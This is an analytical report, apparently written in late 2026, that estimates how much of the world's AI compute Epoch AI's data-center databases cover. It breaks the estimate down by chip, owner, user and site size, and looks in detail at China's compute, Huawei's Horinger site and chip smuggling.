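The database covered 10% to 20% of the world's compute. This is an average of the coverage of each chip, weighted by the chip's share of world compute. Someone who checked only H100s could have thought the database was twice as complete as it was, or more, while someone who checked only TPUs would have thought it nearly useless. The overall share can also change with the mix of chips, even if the coverage of each chip stays the same. For example, if Google's TPUs had doubled their share of world compute in 2025, overall coverage would have fallen.

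Chip-level coverage can also expose errors in the site estimates, because a list can't contain more chips than the vendor has sold. An early version of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimated that Amazon's two large data centers for Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those in use. That would be 93% of Amazon's own total of 1.4 million. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 1 million chips at the two sites would be about 70%.

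The newer database therefore covers Trainium2 far better than it covered AI compute in general that spring. The comparison can't show whether 70% is right, but it rules out there being both 1.3 million chips and a 50% share. A similar comparison for Nvidia's chips would be harder because they are spread over many more owners and sites.

### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, would be useful here because it doesn't depend on chip sales data. It could be tested on GPU Clusters, which Pilz and colleagues found included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest AI training runs in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

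Taken at face value, this overlap suggests 50% coverage, but the comparison with chip production gave only 10% to 20%. An estimate of the world total based on the overlap would have been too low by a factor of 2.5 to 5. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, since one is a share of systems and the other a share of compute. More importantly, the lists weren't independent, because Pilz and colleagues used the database of notable models as one of their main sources, and systems behind famous models get more publicity than others.

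The method fails when some sites are easier to find than others, even if the compilers never read the same sources. Suppose 40 of 200 sites are famous and the other 160 are obscure. Each of two compilers independently finds 90% of the famous sites and 10% of the obscure ones. The table shows the average result.

| | True number | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
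| Famous | 40 | 36 | 36 | 32.4 | 40 |
| Obscure | 160 | 16 | 16 | 1.6 | 160 |
| All sites together | 200 | 52 | 52 | 34 | 80 |

Pooling all sites gives an estimate of 52 × 52 ÷ 34, or about 80, which is well under half the true number. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer on average, but so few obscure sites appear on both lists that the estimate for that group is unreliable. It is 256 if one obscure site is on both lists and 85 if three are. An analyst would also have to know in advance which sites are hard to find.

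### Extrapolating from the sizes of sites

Another possible check starts from the sizes of the listed sites. Statisticians often find that the number of large objects of some kind, such as cities or companies, follows a power law: each time the minimum size halves, the number of objects above it rises by the same factor. If AI data centers follow such a pattern and the list is complete above some size, an analyst can estimate how much compute the smaller sites hold:

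compute at smaller sites = size threshold × number of sites above it × a ÷ (1 − a)

Here a is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the number of sites rises with each halving. The formula works only if that factor is less than 2, because otherwise the small sites would add up to an infinite amount.

Epoch AI's dated history lists 10 sites with at least 200,000 H100e in operation at the end of March 2026, 15 with at least 100,000, and 24 with at least 50,000. Halving the threshold to 100,000 multiplied the number of sites by 1.5, and halving it again multiplied the number by 1.6. The 15 sites with at least 100,000 H100e held 4.0 million of the 4.9 million H100e on the list. The table shows what different factors per halving would imply if the list were complete above 100,000 H100e.

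| Increase in number of sites per halving | Compute at sites under 100,000 H100e | World total | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 million H100e | 6.1 million H100e | 81% |
| 1.6 | 3.2 million H100e | 7.1 million H100e | 69% |
| 1.75 | 6.3 million H100e | 10.3 million H100e | 48% |
| 1.9 | 18.8 million H100e | 22.8 million H100e | 22% |

The factors taken from the list itself imply coverage of 69% to 81%, about three times the 26% that Epoch AI calculated from chip sales. To match the sales-based total, the number of sites would have to rise by a factor of about 1.89 with each halving of site size. A factor that high is possible, because compilers who look for the largest sites first miss a growing share of sites as size falls, and so underestimate the factor. But a few dozen sites are too few to distinguish a factor of 1.75 from one of 1.9, and moving from the lower to the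 higher more than doubles the estimated world total.

The list may also have been missing sites above 100,000 H100e in March. The database grew from 56 sites in June to 99 in November. If some of the added sites were already that large in March, the extrapolation started from too few sites. Older buildings that Epoch AI mostly excludes could hold large clusters too, and extrapolating from newer sites would not reveal them.

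## Coverage by owner and by size of site

A list that covers 46% of the world's AI compute can include nearly all of one company's chips and hardly any of another's. The coverage of a single owner is:

owner-level coverage = operational compute at the owner's listed sites ÷ all the AI compute the owner holds

The older list covered some owners much better than others. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues acknowledged in *GPU Clusters* that its coverage varied across companies, but they believed its overall distribution was broadly representative. That is hard to accept for the distribution across owners, because the list included under 4% of Google's TPUs, and TPUs made up about two-thirds of Google's AI compute at the end of 2024.

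The main difficulty with the newer database is matching dates. Epoch AI's ownership estimates run to the end of 2025, but its headline figures for the largest sites are from late November 2026. By then, Colossus 2 alone had 1,475,000 H100e, 2.7 times everything SpaceX owned at the end of 2025. A coverage of 270% is obviously wrong, but the same mistake is harder to notice for Oracle, because dividing Abilene's current 1,019,000 H100e by Oracle's holdings at the end of 2025 gives a plausible 100%.

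Both quantities in the table are for the end of 2025. The holdings are Epoch AI's estimates, with 90% intervals where it gives them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has the intervals for Google and Meta and dated estimates for several sites. The coverage figures are minimums, because an owner may have other listed sites.

| Owner | Compute owned | At sites with a dated estimate | Coverage |
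|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million H100e (4.3–5.9 million) | – | – |
| Microsoft | about 3.4 million | – | – |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 670,000 (New Carlisle, Madison County) | at least 27% |
| Meta | 2.3 million (1.9–2.8 million) | – | – |
| Oracle | about 1.0 million | 250,000 (Abilene) | at least 25% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 million | 554,000 (Colossus 1 and 2) | about 100% |
| China (official purchases) | about 1.0 million | – | – |
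| CoreWeave | 0.85 million (0.81–0.87 million) | 51,000 (Norway) | at least 6% |
| All others | about 3.4 million | – | – |

The Microsoft figure is the five hyperscalers' combined holdings minus those of the other four, and "all others" is the remainder of the world total. The cells for Google, Microsoft and Meta are empty because the headline figures for their largest sites are a year too late. China's holdings also raise questions about smuggling and location that can't be answered with a single ratio.

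Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch AI's site file on September 4, gives monthly totals for all listed sites, and these set an upper limit on the missing cells. Its total for January 1, 2026 is 6.9 million H100e, about 34% of all the compute delivered by then. This is too high because Globaia draws a straight line between dated estimates. For example, it credits CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, with 23,000 H100e on January 1, though Epoch AI didn't count the building as operational until February 20. Subtracting the sites in the table leaves at most 5.4 million H100e for everyone else. If the site estimates are right, the listed sites covered no more than about 35% of the combined compute of Google, Microsoft, Meta, China and the smaller owners.

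These percentages would be higher if the denominator included only running chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google was running 69% of its chips at the end of 2025 and Meta 74%. If Amazon and Oracle were running three-quarters of theirs, Amazon's minimum would rise from 27% to 36% and Oracle's from 25% to 33%. But the adjustment may differ considerably between owners. CoreWeave, for example, had cut its installation time to weeks by late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it was running about 92% of its compute.

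### Who owns the chips

The ownership estimates start from the number of chips sold. Epoch AI attributes all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to attribute because the company has many customers and doesn't publish its sales to each one.

Nvidia says that its largest customers, the large cloud companies, accounted for about 50% of its data center revenue in most quarters of 2025. Epoch AI divides this share among the companies using analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data center products made up about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21%.

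A share of revenue slightly understates a hyperscaler's share of chips, since the largest buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, then:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and a discount of 5% to 10%, a hyperscaler gets 3% to 6% more chips per dollar. Microsoft, which accounts for 21% of revenue, therefore gets about 22% of the chips, excluding those Nvidia designed for China.

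Epoch AI then adjusts the shares until they agree with Nvidia's statements and with the companies' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% of data center revenue. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI considered this implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

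This procedure makes the combined total for the hyperscalers more certain than any one company's share. For example, Epoch AI gives Amazon and Google about 9% each in 2025 but acknowledges that the split between them may have changed. There is even less evidence for AMD's chips. It comes mainly from one research firm, Omdia, and the 90% interval for Meta's share of AMD's 2025 sales is 30% to 60%.

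By this method, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total. TPUs accounted for 3.7 million (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5.0 million H100e. The figures Epoch AI uses leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, so the estimates for both companies are somewhat too low.

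Two owners' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which company has more. Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out that each interval for Nvidia chips includes uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total. An error in that total moves every owner's figure in the same direction.

Simple accounting errors can also matter as much as uncertainty in the model. On April 15, 2026, nine days after launching the ownership data, Epoch AI corrected a double count that had inflated the total by around 1 million H100e, or 5%. It had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips separately without subtracting them from the "Other" category, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

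The error probably explains why Epoch AI first put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds. Their current 71% share would have been about 68% if the total were 5% larger. The error affected the smaller owners, grouped as "Other", most. An extra million H100e would have made their 3.4 million look about 30% larger and their coverage about a quarter lower. The 46% coverage figure comes from the sales data, which didn't contain the error.

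### Circular estimates

SpaceX's coverage of about 100% is almost useless as a test of the list. Epoch AI had no good sales figure for xAI, so it took the company's holdings from its own estimates for Colossus 1 and 2. The coverage calculation therefore divides those estimates by themselves, which gives 100% even if they are wrong.

The method also misses chips that xAI had received but not yet switched on, so it tends to understate how many chips the company owned, except in one case where Epoch AI added chips delivered shortly before they started running.

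Separate evidence that does not rely on satellite images supports the finding that the list includes nearly all of SpaceX's compute. SpaceX told investors that it had 1.0 gigawatt of compute capacity at the end of March 2026, and stated in its stock market filing that the two Colossus sites together provide about 1.0 gigawatt. The only other SpaceX site in Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data is a 17-megawatt cluster in Atlanta.

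The estimate for Amazon used to have a similar problem, because Epoch AI inferred the total number of Trainium2s from the two large sites that Anthropic uses. Dividing the chips at those sites by that total gives 53% coverage, but this only repeats the assumption about the sites' share. The figure of about 70% based on Amazon's own count avoids this problem, although its numerator still depends on Epoch AI's site estimates.

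Epoch AI estimated from revenue and capital spending that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025. It then checked this against the Abilene site, which had about 250,000 H100e by September, and found it plausible that one very large site would take about half of Oracle's purchases. Epoch AI might have revised the estimate if that share had been much lower or higher, even though it didn't derive the estimate from Abilene.

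Epoch AI also uses the ownership data to guess which chips a building contains, so errors can cancel for a single owner as they do for the world total. For example, if Epoch AI overestimates Google's purchases of TPUv7s, Google's coverage may look right even though the estimates of its compute in the covered data centers and its total compute are both too high.

### The smaller owners

The 3.4 million H100e in the "all others" row are about 17% of the world total, roughly as much as Microsoft appears to own. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them, but thinks neoclouds may hold most of the Nvidia chips in this group, even without CoreWeave, which it lists separately.

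CoreWeave is the best documented of the neoclouds because it is a public company that does little besides AI computing. It disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts that year, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. Epoch AI's formula for data centers gives 1,454 watts for an H100 or H200, including its share of server and network power. If CoreWeave's megawatts refer to IT power, as Epoch AI assumes, the CoreWeave figure is a useful check on the formula because it comes from a whole fleet instead of one site.

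CoreWeave disclosed its power for each quarter of 2025 but not its chips. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated that it had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of the year, plus chips waiting for power.

The other neoclouds look much smaller. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for compute, those 15 companies owned less than 0.85 million H100e, which is a quarter of the "all others" row. In that case, neoclouds could own most of the row only if dozens of still smaller companies, or companies in Asia and elsewhere, owned a large amount. This is weak evidence, because CoreWeave had an interest in citing an estimate that made it look dominant, but it suggests that compute in this group is very spread out.

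Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" overlap with the neoclouds. Governments outside the United States support these projects to build up their own AI capacity, although companies usually own the chips. The projects brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nvidia sold roughly 8 million H100e that year, so 15% would be about 1.2 million.

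The rest of the group includes scientific laboratories and companies that buy chips for their own use. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Epoch AI also places all of AMD's MI300A chips in this group, because AMD designed them mainly for scientific computing at places such as the US national laboratories.

Some of the chips may not belong to their apparent buyers. Epoch AI assumes that smugglers obtained chips through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies, not through the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. It estimates that 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. At the high end, nearly half of the compute in the "all others" row would be in China.

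The list isn't a reliable basis for estimating these owners' coverage, partly because it doesn't always identify them. In late November 2026, Epoch AI named no chip owner for DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, then the fifth-largest site by power at 473 megawatts. The coverage calculated for whoever owns those chips is therefore too low.

### Sites under 100 megawatts

The five largest sites in the database average almost 900 megawatts of IT power and the other 94 average about 120, so the list already includes many modest sites. Sites under 100 megawatts are included mostly because documents about them were available. The table shows five of these, with estimates from Globaia's copy of the database.

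| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Compute | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | SpaceX | 17 MW | 11,000 H100e | Documents filed with a local development authority |
| Dalton, Georgia | CoreWeave | 28 MW | 32,000 H100e | The building owner's investor filings |
| Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 41 MW | 46,000 H100e | The announced number of chips |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | 42 MW | 51,000 H100e | The building owner's announcements |
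| San Antonio, Texas | Microsoft | 47 MW | 45,000 H100e | State building records and satellite images |

Three of the five are in buildings that belong to another company. In Atlanta, xAI shares a building with other tenants, so Epoch AI couldn't tell from the cooling equipment how much power xAI was using. In Dalton, the landlord, Core Scientific, was converting an existing data center for CoreWeave. Core Scientific publishes detailed reports for its shareholders, but a private landlord with a private tenant might publish nothing, and an overhead image would show only an ordinary data center with new cooling equipment.

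Even a site on the list may contain more chips than the database records. The Melbourne building had 53 chillers by May 2026, more than enough for the 18,400 chips that Firmus had announced. Epoch AI counts only the announced chips, which is reasonable for one site but would lower the total if applied to many small sites.

A threshold in megawatts also excludes different amounts of compute in different places. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei data center, with 169 megawatts of IT power, has only about 32,000 H100e, because it believes the site holds Nvidia's slow H20s. CoreWeave's 28-megawatt site in Dalton has slightly more compute. A 100-megawatt threshold would include Zhangbei but exclude Dalton.

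Nobody has published a good estimate of the combined size of the small sites. Epoch AI says only that they "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". If about 38 million H100e were running worldwide in December 2026, the sites outside the database had roughly 20 million of them. Around 450 sites the size of Microsoft's in San Antonio would hold that much. That many could exist, since commercial directories list thousands of data centers, but small neocloud sites can't be the whole explanation.

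Hyperscalers and SpaceX owned about 74% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and everyone else, including China, owned the other 26%. If those proportions still held in December 2026 and the database covered none of the 26%, hyperscalers and SpaceX would account for 28 of the 54 percentage points that the database did not cover. Nearly all of SpaceX's sites are in the database, so those 28 points must belong mainly to hyperscalers. Hyperscalers therefore probably own at least half of the missing compute, some of it in older buildings that the database mostly leaves out. Their share of the gap is even larger because the database does cover some of the other owners' sites.

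This conclusion depends on the central estimate. If coverage were actually 79%, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the smaller owners and China could account for all the missing compute.

### Compute by user

An analyst can also calculate coverage for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, by dividing the compute each one uses at listed sites by its estimated total use. The table shows the results for the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates of use.

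| Developer | Compute used (90% interval) | At sites with a dated estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e (1.25–2.19 million) | 250,000 (Abilene) | at least 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | – | – |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 670,000 (New Carlisle, Madison County) | about 56% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | – | – |
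| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79 million) | 554,000 (Colossus 1 and 2) | about 87% |

Ranking developers by these sites alone would put Anthropic far ahead of OpenAI, although OpenAI almost certainly had more compute. Anthropic's chips were concentrated in a few large Amazon sites, while OpenAI's were spread over many sites belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic's 56% depends on it being the only user of both Amazon sites. That is likely for Madison County but more certain for New Carlisle, which alone would give 39%.

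The estimates of use rest on very different evidence. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to H100e using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. The memo's figure looks closer to the truth, given the site data. If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's compute, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, and the two Amazon sites would account for nearly all of that, leaving little room for the large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. Its spending was probably low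 relative to its capacity because it grew late in the year or because the chips were cheaper.

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab depend on how their parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of Google's 3.4 million running H100e. It calls its Meta estimate "pretty rough" because Meta also uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

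OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their share has probably risen since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Spending is an imprecise measure of compute in H100e, because rental prices rose in 2026 and Anthropic may be paying a premium for some of its newest capacity.

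New rental deals have also made ownership a less reliable indicator of who uses the compute. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs, probably equal to about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX starting in October. The two Colossus sites had about 1.75 million H100e in late November. If both deals went ahead as planned, other companies were using at least a third of the compute listed under SpaceX in an ownership table.

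Anthropic is also becoming an owner. It ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this would be roughly 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. These chips would add about 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. An analyst who kept assigning every TPU to Google would overstate Google's holdings by that amount and understate coverage of Google.

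## How much of China's compute the data capture

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%. The highest comes from the GPU Clusters database, in which Epoch AI found 15% of total performance in China and about three-quarters in the United States as of May 2025. The lowest, just over 5% at the end of 2025, is Epoch AI's estimate by owner. ChinaTalk put the compute available to China at 2.8 million H100e and called this about an eighth of the world total, although it is one-seventh (14%) of a total of 20 million.

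Much of the disagreement is about what to count:

| Estimate | Date | Unit | What counts as China's | Smuggled chips | Chips rented abroad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU Clusters | May 2025 | Performance of listed clusters | Located in China | Only if listed | No | 15% |
| Chip Owners | End of 2025 | H100e | Owned by Chinese companies | No | No | Just over 5% |
| Customs and production records | Since 2022 | AI compute | Located in China | Only if customs recorded them | No | About 10% |
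| ChinaTalk | End of 2025 | H100e | Located in China or rented by Chinese users | Yes | Yes | 14% |

ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, added up four sources of compute. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Source | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 0.46 million (0.40–0.57) | 2% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.90 million (0.56–1.10) | 5% |
| Smuggled | 0.45 million (0.19–1.35) | 2% |
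| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (0.60–1.80) | 5% |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8) | 14% |

Without the rented chips, the total is 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's, which is close to the 10% from customs records. Also removing the smuggled chips, the older A100s and the output of Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei leaves about 1.1 million, or 5.5%, which is close to the ownership figure. The three estimates mostly agree when they count the same chips, but they aren't independent, because Zakaria took many of the sales figures from Epoch AI.

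The smaller Chinese chipmakers account for about 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's T-Head is the largest of them, with an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are slow and come to only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon follows with 44,000 H100e, and Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin have about 26,000 each. Epoch AI's sales data cover Cambricon but none of the others. The others total about 160,000 H100e, which is less than 1% of the world total but nearly a fifth of what Chinese companies have made. Some of Zakaria's counts stop in mid-2025, and they omit the smallest makers because those companies publish no specifications.

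ChinaTalk's interval for the total is probably too wide. ChinaTalk added the low ends of the four estimates to get 1.8 million and the high ends to get 4.8 million, but all four estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the interval would run from roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. A wider range makes sense only if the errors are linked, for example because Chinese companies are better at hiding both smuggling and rentals than Zakaria assumed.

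In a companion article, Nick Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million, by estimating the compute China would need to train its AI models and serve them to users. The two analysts compared results only after finishing. Both estimates are so uncertain that the match may be partly luck, and ChinaTalk says it is confident only that its number is within an order of magnitude.

### China's official totals

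The Chinese government publishes its own totals. The National Data Administration's report on digital development in 2025 gave 1.59 million PFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of that year, according to Gao (2026), in *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. One PFLOPS is 10^15 operations per second. The figure refers to 16-bit operations, and an H100 performs only half as many of these per second as 8-bit ones:

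1.59 × 10^21 ÷ (9.895 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

That is 8% of the world total. An analyst who divided by the H100's 8-bit speed would get 4%.

The result is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e for chips in China, and the government presumably used a different method. But Gao doesn't report which chips the total includes or whether it uses speeds with sparsity, which would make the total up to twice as high as one without sparsity.

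Figures from successive reports also aren't directly comparable. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gave 280 EFLOPS for 2024, where one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS. That figure covers computing power in general and uses 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly. Comparing it with the 1,590 EFLOPS given for 2025 would misleadingly suggest nearly sixfold growth.

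The table converts the main totals to H100e, assuming dense 16-bit operations throughout.

| Issuing body | Date | EFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC and Inspur | 2024 | 725 | 0.73 million |
| Industry ministry (implied by its growth rate) | June 2025 | 789 | 0.80 million |
| National Data Administration | December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| Industry ministry | June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
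| National Data Development Research Institute | June 2026 | 2,400 | 2.43 million |
| National Data Administration | July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.48 million |

*我国智算规模达240万PFLOPS，半年增长50.9%* (JRJ, 2026) reports the research institute's total for June 2026, which is 10% higher than the ministry's total in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026). The two bodies evidently don't count exactly the same machines, so growth rates that mix their figures are unreliable. Combining the ministry's June 2025 figure with the Administration's December figure would make it appear that China's compute doubled in six months.

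Some of the growth may also come from better counting. The institute's total rose by about 0.8 million H100e in the first half of 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that Huawei, the largest domestic supplier, had sold about 650,000 of its 910C chips. Cottier and Bye (2026) put the figure at 907,000 by the end of March 2026 in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. The difference is equivalent to about 200,000 H100e. If that is one quarter's sales, two such quarters would explain only about half the increase. Imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers could explain the rest, but so could older machines that the institute hadn't counted before.

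The government doesn't directly monitor all of this compute either. Gao and Xiang (2026) report in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* that its national platform monitored 1.45 million of the 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 59%, at the end of July 2026. Gao (2025) reports in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* that the platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS in late 2025, which is about 54% of the year-end total if both figures use the same number format. The share the government monitors directly is only slightly larger than the share of the world's compute that Epoch AI's list covers.

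Installed chips may also sit idle. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report from the state think tank CAICT, describes large differences in how heavily AI computing centers are used and singles out those led by local governments or state-owned companies. An official total can therefore be an accurate count of chips and still overstate how much computing Chinese developers get from them.

### Checking the older list against IDC

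The official and market totals help explain why the GPU Clusters database put China's share as high as 15%. According to the journalist Gu, the market research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur estimated in early 2025 that China's AI compute in 2024 was 725.3 EFLOPS. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 730,000 H100e. Vendors had delivered roughly 8 to 10 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2024, so China's share would have been 7% to 9%.

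The database was therefore probably missing a larger share of the compute outside China than inside it, including nearly all of Google's TPUs. This is consistent with Federal Reserve staff treating the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because a list can understate China's compute in H100e and still overstate its percentage of the total.

The comparison is rough because the IDC figure may include machines too small for the database. The database also covered only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China, so most of the Chinese compute it recorded must have been in other chips or in clusters with unidentified chips.

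### Chinese sites on the newer list

The newer AI Data Centers database has at least four sites in China: Huawei's Horinger and Wuhu, Alibaba's Zhangbei and VNET's Bayin Ulanqab. Epoch AI's estimates for the first three add up to 166,000 H100e. Cottier and Bye think VNET's site probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger's 81,000, which would bring the four to about 250,000, a tenth of the official total for July 2026.

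Any further Chinese sites on the list would raise this share, but the share is very unlikely to reach the database's worldwide coverage of 46%. That would require roughly another 900,000 H100e, or 11 more sites the size of Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match Horinger, VNET's and Wuhu. Epoch AI's database now puts Wuhu well below Horinger.

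Much of China's compute may be in medium-sized clusters, which a search for the largest sites would miss. China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025, according to Gao's report on the official figures. A cluster of 10,000 Huawei 910Bs equals only about 3,400 H100e, so adding one raises coverage far less than adding a large American site, though it takes nearly as much work. The search is somewhat easier because China's eight national computing hubs hold nearly 90% of its AI compute, according to JRJ.

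Researchers also have less evidence about Chinese sites once they find them. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied on images, company disclosures and a local government notice that one building had passed a completion step, rather than the permits available for many American sites.

The buildings can also be harder to interpret. Substations are often indoors, and nearly identical buildings on one campus may contain very different equipment. The chips are the hardest to identify, because a Chinese owner may combine several domestic types with Nvidia's, as Huawei appears to do at Wuhu. Owners of smuggled chips also have good reason not to publish an inventory.

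### The Horinger data center

Huawei's data center in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. It is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the campus now has West, South and North zones.

All three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings. Satellite images show many cooling towers and chillers on the roofs in the West and South zones but far fewer in the North. AI servers use so much power that a building with little cooling is unlikely to hold many of them, so Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone. Counting buildings instead of cooling units would have greatly overestimated the site's AI compute.

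That left four finished buildings. The cooling model gave them a combined IT capacity of 286 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplied this by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, which gives roughly 216 megawatts.

To tell which buildings were running, the researchers looked for signs of activity on the roofs. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and a moving blade has shifted in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives this timeline for the whole site:

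| Building | Running by | Total IT power | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| 6 (South) | February 2028 (estimate) | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

No image shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the mix of chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 of the newer 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would then have about 11% of all the 910Cs sold, which they found plausible for one of Huawei's main sites. This check would rule out a gross overestimate, but 5% or 20% might have seemed plausible too.

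The 90% interval for Horinger's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The low end is plausible given the revision at Wuhu. If Horinger also turned out to hold mostly Nvidia H20s, its compute estimate would fall sharply without any change in its power.

Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger has 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, the largest data center in the world. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the figure to 5.5%. Even the upper end of the interval for Horinger's compute would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's.

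The gap is much smaller when measured by power. Horinger has 14% of the IT power of Colossus 2, which gets about 2.6 times as much compute from each megawatt. A ranking of data centers by megawatts would therefore overstate China's position in compute. Building 6 may widen this difference in 2028, since Epoch AI expects it to add 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100e. One report describes a second phase that would bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI hasn't confirmed it.

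### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate how much compute smugglers brought into China through the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method follows chips as they leave the legal supply chain:

smuggled compute = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

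Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism that total 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips (about 141,000 H100e). In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 would come to about 111,000 H100e, but nobody has shown that they all went to China.

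Epoch AI discounts the allegations for possible errors and assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e. The detection rate affects the estimate most, because a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%, and Epoch AI considers both possible.

The second method looks at the market for banned chips inside China:

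smuggled compute = number of sellers × compute sold per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

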